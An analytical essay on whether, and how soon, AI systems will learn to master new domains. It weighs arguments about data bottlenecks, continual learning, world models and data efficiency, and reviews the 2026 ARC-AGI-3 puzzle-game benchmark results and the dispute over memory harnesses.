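The study is a weak reply to Reed on new domains. Most of the collections came from the same web archive, so the gains came largely from selecting better pages from a limited stock, and no such pages exist for the insurer's new kind of claim. The study supports Reed's view that data have mattered more than algorithms, at least in small models, but it didn't test his claim that useful new data must come from working in the domain.

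### Whether AI could learn on the job

Continual learning would let AI collect the missing data while it worked. A developer could release a system without first teaching it every trade, as long as it could learn each one quickly on the job. Reed replies that researchers can't develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Evolution had such a set, but automated researchers in a data centre would have no reliable way to tell which of two learning methods was better for work they had never seen.

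Reed's argument about T2 depends on this premise. Even if he is right that skill needs practice, that the records are missing and that simulations are poor substitutes, a system that could master the new insurance claims after thirty real cases would still be a dynamic-domain AI, because it would get its practice from those cases. His other premises make T2 late only if nobody can build such a system without first using AI in a great many real jobs.

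Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) rejects this view, arguing that trained networks generalise badly but learning algorithms generalise well. For example, AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Similarly, human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people now use it to study string theory. Forethought proposes that automated researchers develop a learning algorithm on coding and mathematics, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft or using accounting software and awkward government computer systems. They would also try it on a few real jobs, and keep revising it until it worked on all of them.

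AlphaZero is a weak example, because every game it learned had exact rules and a clear result. Human learning is a much better one, since people can learn string theory even though nothing on the savanna resembled it. But human learning evolved through use on real problems, many with slow and confusing feedback, so the example partly supports Reed too.

Digital tests could also miss the harm mistakes cause, which Narayanan considers as important as the difficulty of collecting data. A learner that improves by trying everything might do very well at World of Warcraft but badly at settling claims, where each failed experiment harms a customer. The few real jobs Forethought includes might reveal this problem if the researchers chose them well. Narayanan told Cotra that strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations, would count against his view.

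Forethought has the better argument, mainly because no leading AI company is as isolated as Reed's imaginary laboratory. Barber and Denain mention partnerships between Anthropic and the biology software company Benchling, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. These companies could give AI some real problems to learn from long before it had spread through the whole economy. Reed's premise would be much stronger if a good learner needed experience in hundreds of industries, but he gives no reason to think so.

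He has a stronger case about how long it takes to gather data. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. It admits that skills specific to one role would take longer, because an AI might have to shadow the only person who does the job. Many firms would also refuse to share their data, although Forethought thinks exclusive deals and competition would overcome most of this resistance. It expects that, after a period of software-only acceleration, AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

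Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the work and answered the AI's questions, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would fail. He thinks delays like this would add several years. McIntyre also says such recordings are probably too unstructured for current methods, though a better learner might be able to use them.

Forethought concedes that missing data could slow AI research as well. Models can work well with the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it, but there would be almost no such material about an important technique that an AI invented last week. AI research would start to look like a new domain, and a system that had matched human researchers might fall behind them again. Forethought expects this and the shortage of better-than-human examples to slow software-only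 acceleration, but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

### Parallel and serial practice

The effect on the interval depends on how much of the practice can happen at the same time. Suppose Reed is right that researchers can develop a general learner only by giving it practice in N varied, real domains. Each domain takes k weeks, the company can run m of them at once, and it needs r rounds because early versions of the learner fail. The work then takes

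r × k × ⌈N/m⌉ weeks,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of batches. The numbers below are illustrative and use N = 200.

| Arrangement | Weeks per domain (k) | Domains at once (m) | Rounds (r) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain at a time | 12 | 1 | 1 | 46 years |
| Batches of 20 | 12 | 20 | 1 | 2.3 years |
| All domains together | 12 | 200 | 1 | 12 weeks |
| All together, with slow feedback and failed attempts | 100 | 200 | 3 | 5.8 years |

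A rich company can increase m. A commenter on *We run out of data in 2028-2031* asked what it would cost to give every major job the same treatment as mathematics and coding. Barber and Denain's figures allow a rough estimate. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, and Mechanize estimates that training on each one uses about $2,400 of computing. If each of the 200 domains needed 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, making them would cost $2 billion and training on them another $4.8 billion. The total of $6.8 billion is well below the about $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

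Staff would be a bigger problem than money. If each of two million tasks took an engineer a week, the work would occupy about 40,000 people for a year. Tasks that elaborate would also cost more than $1,000 each. Barber and Denain's interviewees already found it hard to maintain quality as they expanded. AI could do more of this work, as it has begun to at Mechanize, but it would have to judge tasks in fields where it was still weak.

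Money and staff can do little about k when the delay comes from outside events, such as the insurer's wait for an appeal. A company could avoid the delay by choosing 200 domains with quick feedback. The resulting learner would work in those domains, but the company would still have to find out, one appeal at a time, whether it could handle the insurer's claims.

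## The view that mastering new domains needs a different kind of learning

Some researchers expect that scaling up the present combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning will let AI master more domains, but that even a system trained in 200 domains would be slow to learn a new one. They think T2 will not arrive until there is a different method of learning. They disagree about what is missing, and so about how long that might take and how suddenly T2 would then arrive.

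### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that AGI is the wrong goal because people aren't general either. One of the four is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief scientist of Meta's fundamental AI research. In their account, evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, such as moving, seeing and planning, and people mistake this range for generality because they can't perceive their own blind spots. People are bad at chess, for example. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards, and it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better than he does.

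Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected this argument in December 2025. They said it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any computable task given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks the human brain has it. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither ability, because even if a brain could compute anything in principle, people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

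That answer is probably right about possible problems, but it matters little for T2, because tasks that no person could learn don't count for or against a system. The system needs to learn roughly as widely as people do, whether or not we call that "general".

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), an AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They prefer this to OpenAI's definition of AGI because the list of economically valuable tasks to test would never stop growing. SAI is close to T2 but more demanding, since it covers every human task. The paper sets no minimum speed and doesn't define "useful", so two people could accept the definition and still disagree by years about when SAI arrives.

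The paper also argues for specialisation. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning algorithm does best on every possible problem, and the tendency of some tasks to interfere with one another when a single network learns them all. An AI that both predicted protein structures and folded laundry would probably do worse at each than a specialist. The theorem supports this only weakly, because it gives equal weight to all possible problems, and most of those have no pattern to learn. Real domains have a lot in common, and general-purpose models now have the best scores in mathematics, programming and freelance work.

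Specialisation is also compatible with T2, since a system could build its own specialist for the week-old board game. Whatever built the specialist would be the important part, and it would have to work in many fields.

### Predicting situations instead of words

Goldfeder and colleagues think the most promising route is self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data, so nobody has to label the examples. They acknowledge that language models already learn this way in pretraining. But they propose that a model predict a compact description of a situation rather than fragments of text, and ignore details that don't affect what happens next. When a glass slides off a table, such a model would track the glass and the floor but not every reflection.

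This kind of model, called a world model, is an internal simulation that lets a system try out actions before taking them. With a good world model, the insurer's system could predict how a claimant would react to a refusal without refusing anyone. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry small models of reality in their heads. The article also describes a 2024 experiment on a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests that it had learned descriptions of journeys but not a usable map.

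Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more doubtful. She has said that "world model" has become a label for everything current AI lacks. Researchers haven't settled what such a model should represent, or whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce flexible intelligence.

DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned a world model, or simulation, of the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised inside it. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds, a task that takes thousands of steps, without practising in the real game. It also learned most of how a player's actions change the game when only 100 of those hours included a record of key presses and mouse movements. This greatly reduces the need for recorded actions, but a brand-new domain would have no such recordings to learn from.

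Goldfeder and colleagues have another objection to language models, which is that small errors accumulate. If a model goes wrong at each step with probability e, and it can never recover, its chance of completing n steps correctly is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 0.1%, P is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent. A model that notices a mistake can go back and correct it. If it couldn't, long projects such as the Navier–Stokes proof would have been hopeless. The argument is stronger where mistakes can stay hidden for months, as with the insurer's claims.

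The paper gives no date for SAI and allows for more than one design. It criticizes AI companies for concentrating on language models, which narrows the search for alternatives. If that is right, the time between AI beating humans in several domains and being able to master new ones depends partly on how much effort goes into other approaches.

### Marcus's reading of GPT-6 Astra

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised the industry's reliance on language models for years. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that these models will probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, though AGI could. For nearly a decade he has campaigned for symbolic world models, which represent a situation as explicit facts and rules that a system can manipulate much as people do algebra.

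On 3 September 2026, the organisation ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra wrote itself compact notes of this kind while working out unfamiliar puzzle games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". He considered Astra a genuine advance, but thought the key question was how robust its new ability is. He expected it to fail many times on open-ended real-world tasks and to perform best where a computer can check the result. He stressed that his verdict was very tentative, partly because outsiders knew so little about how Astra works.

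That lack of information makes the result hard to interpret. Astra's notes were a form of text, so a system that writes can evidently build a working model of a new environment, at least sometimes. If OpenAI achieved this with more of its usual training, building such a model doesn't require the new method Marcus thought it did. If OpenAI changed the design, he was right that a new method was needed, but part of that method already exists. Either possibility suggests a shorter interval than his earlier criticism of language models implied, provided the ability works outside puzzle games.

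At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, also agreed on ten tasks for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. gleem reproduces the list in *On Progress Toward AGI*. Some tasks require excellence in an established field, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book. The task closest to T2 is learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and then solving original puzzles in it. In September, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Success at the video-game task would be good evidence of quick learning, although a system could know the basics of a game and still lose to experienced players.

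### Generality as a single property

Hassabis's defence of human generality resembles Yudkowsky's older argument, made against Hanson, that one design can open up many domains at once. The essay *general intelligence* illustrates this argument with the example that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. The essay infers that something in the human brain amounts to a central ability to learn domains for which evolution supplied no instinct.

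Thane Ruthenis goes further in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, arguing that a system either has this ability or lacks it. Ruthenis compares the ability to Turing-completeness, the property of a computer that can run any program if it has enough memory. A machine that falls just short of it cannot run some programs at all. Ruthenis thinks human thought has crossed a similar line, because people can invent a new concept, build further concepts from it, and so understand anything from particle physics to the plot of a novel. Ruthenis presents this as a way to make sense of the outlook of Yudkowsky and a few others, but doesn't claim to speak for them.

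Ruthenis doubts that larger language models will be able to master new domains. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. Ruthenis thinks the model does this by filling in a blank in an arithmetic template it already had, not by learning something new. Broader templates cover whole fields, such as mathematical reasoning or literary analysis, and the model can combine them to discuss the meaning of life in the style of Genghis Khan. But on this view only training can add a template, so a model with enough of them will seem general until it meets a domain that needs a new one.

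On this view, the interval could be very long, since developers could add templates for decades without getting closer to T2. It could also end abruptly. Language models already use enormous amounts of computing power, so the first system with the missing ability might have far more computing power than it needs. Ruthenis thinks it could go from barely general to far more capable than people within a few steps of a single training run. Ruthenis also describes a slower possibility, in which the new ability starts out weak and contributes too little for anyone to notice. Early humans similarly had modern-sized brains for thousands of years before they built civilisations.

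The comparison with Turing-completeness supports a sharp line between general and non-general systems better than it supports a jump in ability. Very simple computers are Turing-complete, but they aren't very capable. Once a machine is Turing-complete, it improves through more memory and better programs, neither of which has an obvious threshold. A system could therefore become general in Ruthenis's sense but still learn too slowly to beat anybody, and reach T2 only later, perhaps through gradual improvement.

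*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises a broader objection by rejecting the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale running from narrow systems through humans to superintelligence. The uneven abilities of current models fit that criticism fairly well. They would be less of a problem for Ruthenis if every failure involved a missing template, but it is hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it lacks a concept or has used it badly. Steady progress at learning unfamiliar things would be better evidence against a sharp threshold, because Ruthenis's view implies almost no such progress before the threshold and a great deal soon after it.

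### A teenager and a robotaxi

Data efficiency is easier to measure than generality, and AI looks far worse than people on it. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours. Waymo's driverless cars had logged millions of hours by August 2025, and the company was still working towards driving on highways and in snow. If the total was five million hours, the cars had used at least 50,000 times as much practice. The gap is even larger for language. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while developers train leading models on tens of trillions of text fragments.

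The driving comparison is unfair in several ways. A sixteen-year-old has spent roughly 90,000 waking hours learning how objects move, what pedestrians want and what a red light means. If all those hours count as practice, the gap shrinks from a factor of 50,000 to about 55. Many of Waymo's hours were also spent on paid journeys rather than training, and a robotaxi company needs its cars to drive much better than a newly licensed teenager.

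The car's computer is another handicap because it limits the size of the network, and larger networks generally learn more from the same data. The one Tesla has used has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion four-bit weights. Second Thoughts gives 100 trillion as the usual estimate for connections in a human brain, about 3,000 times the number of weights.

Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on what they already know. They disguised the things a player would normally recognise in a simple platform game, such as ladders, spikes and keys. When they hid the main visual cues together, players took more than twenty minutes to finish instead of under two. Many explored almost at random and memorised what worked. Most of these changes hardly affected an AI agent playing a smaller, related game, because it had no prior knowledge of what the objects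 were for.

Evolution gives people a further head start, though its size is hard to estimate. Second Thoughts notes that the human genome contains a few billion bits, guesses that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of choices refined by natural selection, and concludes that current AI designs are crude by comparison. This head start can also make the comparison unfair to AI, since a newborn's brain has already benefited from hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, while an untrained network starts with random weights.

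T2 doesn't require a system to start from nothing, however. People bring what they gained from evolution and childhood to a new domain, and the system can bring everything it learned in training. The comparison is between how much *further* experience each needs. On this measure language models look much better, because they can often use an unfamiliar notation after a single example. In 2025 Second Thoughts still questioned, as the GPT-3 paper had, whether models learn from examples or only recognise them, and cited their trouble with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Astra's results on the newer ARC-AGI-3 have greatly weakened that evidence, though the doubt could still be justified in messier domains.

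### How much of the gap remains

A stricter experiment would account for what people learn before they first drive, by giving a learning system the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by thirty hours in a real car. No known general-purpose method would then drive as well as a person. If one existed, Waymo and Tesla could presumably have developed their self-driving cars with much less work. The counterargument is that such a method might need a network too large for a car, or more computing power than anyone has wanted to use. Nobody has run the full experiment, so it can't show whether a major idea is missing.

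Children also learn language while seeing, hearing and touching things. By one rough estimate, a twelve-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about fifteen times as much information as the largest public text collections contain. But *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, by the writer Gwern, points out that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, which they couldn't have if the quantity of sensory data were critical. Gwern also doubts that choosing what to learn about explains why children learn efficiently, since the things they choose don't seem especially informative.

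Nor does size explain much of the gap in language. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula for a language model's prediction error L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, E is the error no model can remove, and the other symbols are constants. Suppose a developer balances the model so that the second and third terms are equal. An infinitely large network would reduce the second term to zero, so the third could double without making the model any worse. A later correction of the formula puts β at about 0.37, which means that the developer could manage with 2^(1/0.37), or about 6.5, times less data. That is a useful saving, but a tiny part of a gap of more than 100,000 times. The formula covers only one kind of network, so brains may gain more from their size than it implies.

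Making better use of each experience could help more. EfficientZero V2, a successor to the Atari system of 2021, also learns a model of each game, uses it to plan, and relearns from old play as it improves. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 games. But on Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player must explore for a long time, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for a person. The insurer's new claims are more like Private Eye than a shooting game because their feedback is slow.

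Long tasks make this worse. Second Thoughts observes that reinforcement learning gets roughly one bit of information from each attempt, namely whether it succeeded. That is tolerable when an attempt takes a minute, but on a month-long project, a person who learns from every conversation and small setback has an enormous advantage.

The evidence partly supports this view. The most dramatic ratios exaggerate the gap, because they compare experienced people with untrained networks. But a real gap remains where feedback is slow, and the known remedies, such as world models and repeated study of past experience, haven't yet worked together in a system that can enter any field. They also tend to reduce the data needed by using more computation. If combining them is enough, T2 could follow from several years of engineering. Otherwise, the interval includes the time needed to find a new idea.

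### Why a missing method has no date

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a change of paradigm as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are scaling up existing systems, combining many agents, and using AI to improve AI. Several could operate at once. For example, a company could keep enlarging its language models while its automated researchers looked for a replacement. The report mainly covers what happens after human-level AI, but its figures for computing power are also relevant to how soon a new way of learning could become practical.

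Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on computation grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of each unit. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. At that rate, a learner that needed a thousand times as much computation as today's would take up the same share of the available computing power in three years as today's does now. This growth could make it practical to save data by using more computation on each example, and some methods that do this may already exist in small experiments.

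A new method might also arrive without anyone noticing a clear break. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. A language model that gradually acquired a better memory, a world model and regular updates to its weights could end up learning very differently, and people might still disagree about whether the method was new.

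Progress could slow if the current approach reaches its limits by the end of the decade, if each further gain in ability requires exponentially more computation, or if more capable systems are so expensive to run that they use up the savings from cheaper computing. Even if progress in learning stalled, existing abilities could keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task will fall at least fourfold a year, even if hardware spending grows more slowly. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Cross-domain AI would then be widespread, but T2 might be no closer.

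None of this turns "a new method is needed" into a forecast. Suppose researchers have the same chance h of finding the method in any given year. The chance that they find it within t years is

1 − (1 − h)ᵗ,

and the median wait is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h) years.

| Chance of discovery each year (h) | Median wait |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 1.9 years |

Someone certain that language models will never reach T2 could still believe any of these figures. Some people who agree that current algorithms lack something fundamental think AGI is far off because nobody knows how to supply it. Others expect the missing algorithm to be so efficient that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI, so T2 would follow soon after the discovery. Even a method that needed a data centre might spread quickly, as reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks did when it became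 a central part of training at every leading company during 2025.

The value of h could also change. It would rise if automated researchers could test many more ideas than people can, or fall if the easier ideas ran out. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the field has put too much of its effort into one kind of model, h may already be lower than it could be.

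## Tests of learning in unfamiliar environments

If current AI lacks a method for learning new domains, it should do badly in unfamiliar environments. The most direct test of this so far is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, a model scored 99.9%. People now disagree about how much of that score came from the model itself, and about how much results on puzzle games show about the ability to do real work.

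### How the games work

The games follow two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which used static puzzles. The solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report on the new test, argues that these puzzles were probably no longer new to the leading models. A company could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. As evidence, the report says that Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the benchmark's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt neither named the benchmark nor explained the colours. Training on millions of near-copies prepares a model for the domain, so a high score would be weak evidence about T2.

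ARC Prize therefore keeps most of the new games secret. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, but official scores for commercial models come from 55 hidden games, and the ARC Prize competition uses another 55. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly rely on different ideas.

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so players can rely only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some of them fall.

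ARC Prize also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. This is a rare attempt to quantify novelty, but it compares the games only with each other.

### The human baseline and the score

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, normally limited to 20 minutes, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

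For each level, ARC Prize ranked the people who finished by how many actions they had used, and took the median as the human baseline. If h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the AI used, the AI's score for that level is

S = (h/a)².

The ratio h/a is capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

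| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 4.75 out of 15, so the AI scores only 31.7% for the game, even though it finished four of the five levels and never used more than twice as many actions as a person. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that find the answer by trying everything. Without the squaring, the AI would have scored 43.3%.

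The four models that ARC Prize tested at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, which is too low for harsh marking to explain. ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, and an AI that only just finished every level within that limit would still score 4%. The four models must therefore have failed to finish most of the levels.

The human figure is more questionable. ARC Prize (2026) announced the test by saying that humans score 100%, but that is the level of the median person among those who finished, and on some games up to eight in ten people may have failed. The forum user momom2 called the contrast between humans and AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen a measure that guaranteed the result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average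 tester scored 48%. The criticism of the 100% claim is fair, but it also means that an AI scoring 100% is well ahead of the average person, which makes the later AI results more impressive.

### Scores from March to December 2026

For a few months the leading models made no progress. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and examines 160 of their attempts. The models usually identified what a key did but couldn't use that to form a plan. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container before dipping it to copy the target pattern.

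The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as the arcade classic Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea. Finishing a level could also mislead them. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. It kept that theory in the next level, where it was no longer good enough to succeed, and got stuck.

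Scores then rose quickly. The table separates results under ARC Prize's standard test conditions from results using memory features that the model's developer supplies.

| Reported | System | Standard conditions | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | No result |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No result |
| July, on the easier public games | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
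| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | No result |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No result |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results that ARC Prize released on the 4th. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

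Scores under standard conditions rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in a little over five months, passing through 7.8% and 30.2%. Although the rise was fast, the intermediate scores are some evidence against Ruthenis's view that a system either has a general ability to learn or lacks it completely.

Outside developers made progress too. The ARC Prize competition requires entrants to publish their solutions and run them offline on modest hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%, but nobody has won it yet. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open Chinese model, a single graphics card and nine hours of running time. The entry's agents test a guess about the rules with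 a few moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files.

The winner of a trial competition in summer 2025 scored 12.58% with a system that mostly searched, guided by a network that learned which actions would change the screen. So within about a year, the best small systems went from informed trial and error to something much more like forming and testing theories. But entrants built these systems for the games, so their scores are weaker evidence about T2 than a general-purpose model's score.

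### Memory or preparation

The dispute over Astra's two scores is about what information a model may keep between moves. Under standard conditions, ARC Prize uses the same minimal harness for every company's model. The harness passes on only the notes the model writes in its visible replies and discards the private reasoning behind each move.

OpenAI complained on 29 July that this made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of the game. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Together they raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as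 much text.

ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that were designed for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but he was fine with general settings that every customer could use, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results under a second condition, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use its developer's memory features.

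The argument for counting the higher score is that a person playing one of the games remembers why they pressed the last key, and would do much worse if they forgot all their reasoning after each move. The settings also contain no information about the games, and OpenAI built them for ordinary work.

ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. Deciding what to write down is part of learning, and people learning a trade have to do it too. A shared harness also makes companies' models easier to compare. With the adapter, some of what Astra carries forward is hidden from everyone outside OpenAI.

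Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with no extra reasoning, 34 points more than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. Many reports, including one from Constantin's own outlet, also compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter.

That comparison is unfair, but the title is an overstatement. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With similar memory features, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden ones. Astra learns much better than Sol with or without these features, and both models do better with them.

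In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% at the low reasoning setting, which suggests that memory matters a lot. With private reasoning off, Astra probably did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept. At the low setting, it probably did more of its thinking in private and then lost it.

The adapter doesn't count as preparation for the domain, because nobody made it for these games. It is harder to say the same of a custom harness. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that Duke University researchers developed while looking at a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

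Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a more general design in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. It reached about 99% on the public games with two Claude models. For any game that scored below 80, this figure uses the better of that result and a rerun with the stronger model. Writing down a theory and testing it is useful in almost any field, so this harness is less like coaching for the test. But people still told the models to work this way, and an AI that reached T2 would do so without being told.

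Training on thousands of invented games could also make preparation look like an ability to learn new ones, as it could in Patel's video-game test, and outsiders can't rule this out for Astra. The hidden games differ from the public ones, which limits the advantage, but they still share a screen, controls and a general style.

### The rules Astra wrote for itself

Astra's notes show how it avoided the mistakes of the spring. ARC Prize found that it kept compact notes on each game, covering where the objects were, how they affected each other and what it planned to do next. In a game with coloured parts that change length, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another game, it recorded the turn number, its position and direction, and that it was carrying nothing. Nobody had given it this notation. Other models had done something similar,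 but less precisely.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. This efficiency surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it eventually won.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for the combat rules, one for moving guards, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. An AI that can do this might also be able to build its own simulator of the week-old board game in T2. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize credits the result to the model and its software together.

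Astra's advantage is in how little experience it needs, not how little computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score doesn't count computation between moves. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. That is acceptable for T2, which limits experience but not computation, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to pay for the system's work.

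The same paper argues that perception affects scores more than planning does. People see a picture, while the model usually receives a grid of numbers and has to work out which squares form an object. If this is right, the spring scores partly reflected how poorly models perceived the grid, and their ability to learn has improved less since March than the scores suggest. *ARC-AGI-3* disagrees, because Opus 4.6 read the same grids well enough to win one game once it had the right strategy. One game is weak evidence, however, and the strategy may have included a better way to read the grid.

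Playing efficiently also does not show that Astra learned as people do. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that a person and a model may use the same number of moves without having formed the same concepts or corrected the same wrong guesses. T2 requires only that the system outperform people, so a system that learns in a completely different way could still meet it. But how Astra learns matters for predicting what it would do elsewhere. A person who quickly works out an unfamiliar game will probably also cope with an unfamiliar office, but nobody yet knows whether the same is true of Astra.

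### What the puzzle games leave out

ARC Prize itself says that beating ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove that a system is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. None of this is true of the insurer's new claims, and two similar claims might end differently depending on the judge. The games also have no human opponents who adapt, as a company's competitors would.

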